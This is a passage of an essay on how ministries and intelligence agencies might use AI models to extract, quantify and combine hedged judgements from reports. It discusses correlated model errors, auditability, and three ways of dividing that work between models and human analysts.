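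Models can introduce their own bias. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues imagine governments using AI to help them negotiate an IPCC summary. Countries that depend on Chinese technology might get different results from those that depend on American technology. The scenario is hypothetical, but a ministry can test for such bias by swapping the names of governments or parties in a report and checking whether the model's reading changes.

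The ministry also needs to know which reports went into each number. If the agency behind Report A retracts it, the ministry has to drop Report C as well, because C relied on A. The average would then fall from 0.67 to Report B's 0.60, which is below the threshold. Without a list of sources, officials might keep quoting the old figure.

### The same error in every agency

If several agencies use similar models, they may all misread a report in the same way and take their agreement as confirmation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, they classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

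On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula used earlier for correlated reports then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2,

so the nine models were worth about two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel.

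Adding more models wouldn't have helped much, since at this correlation no number of them is worth more than 2.6 independent ones. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Mixing developers didn't help much either, since the average correlation was 0.39 for models from different companies and about 0.44 for models from the same one. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

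According to Defense One, the CIA is looking to buy AI from several companies because Ellis doesn't want one company's decisions to limit how the agency uses it. Buying from several protects the agency if one company withdraws a model or restricts its use. It gives much less protection against misreading a report, because a replacement model may make the same mistake.

In Kohli's test, the models classified sentence pairs rather than giving probabilities, and several of the models are now old. Deciding what a sentence implies is fairly similar to interpreting a hedge, but less similar to forecasting an election. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, so a shared "error" could be a defensible reading that most people didn't choose. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimates that the comparable figure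 for panels of people is 4.0 to 5.8, though this calculation draws answers at random from the pooled responses, so it can't detect habits that particular people share.

Human analysts trained on the same manual will also make some of the same mistakes. Agencies want everyone to read "likely" the same way, as long as that reading is correct. Pfaff recommends combining several models with human judgement to keep everyone from converging on one answer. Kohli's results suggest that the human judgement is the more useful part of that advice. The report's author is the best person to ask what a hedged phrase means.

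### The case for delegating

People have many of these faults too. They import their own views, as Morell did with Iraq, and they can disagree with each other. According to the Cabinet Office, Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams doing the same task agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Think Digital Partners gives no details of how officials measured this, and agreement doesn't prove accuracy. If the analysts saw the tool's answers first, they could also have deferred to them, which would have raised the 83%. Still, a ministry that relies on one human team should worry that another team would have given it a different answer.

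Analysts often avoid numbers, which leaves the decision-maker to supply them. Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama was in a worse position than the analysts to weigh their estimates, because he knew less about the evidence and the people. They suggest appointing a "synthesizer" to judge how plausible each estimate is, rather than to analyse the intelligence. A model could prepare a draft for that person. It could also help where there is too much to read. The climate literature doubles every five to six years, according to the IPCC paper, and authors can no longer review it all by hand.

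A pipeline's steps are also easier to check than a person's. An auditor can rerun the calculation with one report removed, but nobody can do this with the reasoning that took Obama from a range of 30–95% to 50/50. Rerunning it requires the same model, and companies update and withdraw models, so a result from 2026 may be impossible to reproduce in 2029. An agency can avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight model, which its developer lets users download. Even then, an auditor can see the model's inputs and outputs in the log but can't tell from them why it answered as it did.

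The IPCC paper's statement that AI cannot assign likelihood ratings makes more sense as a claim about authority than about ability, since the best forecasting systems now do about as well as professional forecasters. Buck and colleagues point out that the IPCC exists partly to produce a consensus that governments accept, and that its value lies partly in the discussions among hundreds of researchers. A model's rating of "likely" could be correct without anyone having agreed to it. An official deciding whether to fund a contingency plan doesn't need that kind of consensus.

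### Three ways to divide the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the model extracts the judgements and people quantify them. This keeps the model's beliefs out of the numbers, provided that it copies the hedges exactly, and makes an analyst responsible for each number. The model can still miss a judgement, so somebody has to search a sample of the reports by hand. The arrangement is also slow, and different analysts will put different numbers on the same phrase.

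The model can instead propose a number for each judgement, which the author then confirms or corrects. Of the three arrangements, only this one checks the model's reading against what the author meant. However, an author who sees "70%" first may accept it as close enough. The ministry should therefore ask for the author's number before showing them the model's, and discuss any large difference with them. The arrangement fails if the author is unreachable or revises their number to suit the decision they want.

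In the third arrangement, the model extracts, quantifies and combines the experts' judgments, and the result goes straight into a decision. The CIA's report without human authors is the nearest public example, though nothing suggests that producing it involved converting other experts' hedges. This arrangement is the fastest and has the most ways to fail without anyone noticing. The pipeline in the invented test record wouldn't be suitable for this arrangement, because it misread "possible" and counted a reworded copy as new evidence.

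Pfaff wants agencies to mark what AI contributed, describe the prompts, and keep audit logs. The table applies this to the three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who answers for the number | What to keep on record |
|---|---|---|
| Model extracts, people quantify | The analyst who chose it | The original reports, the quoted passages, the model's version and instructions, the search for missed judgements, and each analyst's number, range and reasons |
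| Model proposes, authors confirm | The author for the reading, and a named official for the combined figure | The extraction record, the author's first number, the model's number, the final number, and the reason for any change |
| Model decides | The official who authorised it | Every input, setting and output, the test results for that version, the decisions it may make, who can stop it, and everyone who received the number |

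All three records should also include the formula for combining the reports, the assumed base rate, any shared sources, and the separate estimates behind the final figure.

The second arrangement fits the election best. There are only two authors to call, since Report C adds nothing of its own, and the decision is close enough to the threshold that their answers could change it. If neither author will talk, an analyst can put a range on each hedge instead.

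Letting the model decide makes more sense when the number only determines what people read next. If the ministry receives 400 reports a month, a model could pick the 20 that suggest the greatest risk of a postponed election. An analyst would lose half an hour on a report whose risk the model overestimated. The model could also underestimate the risk in an important report and leave it unread, so analysts should read a few of the other 380, chosen at random.
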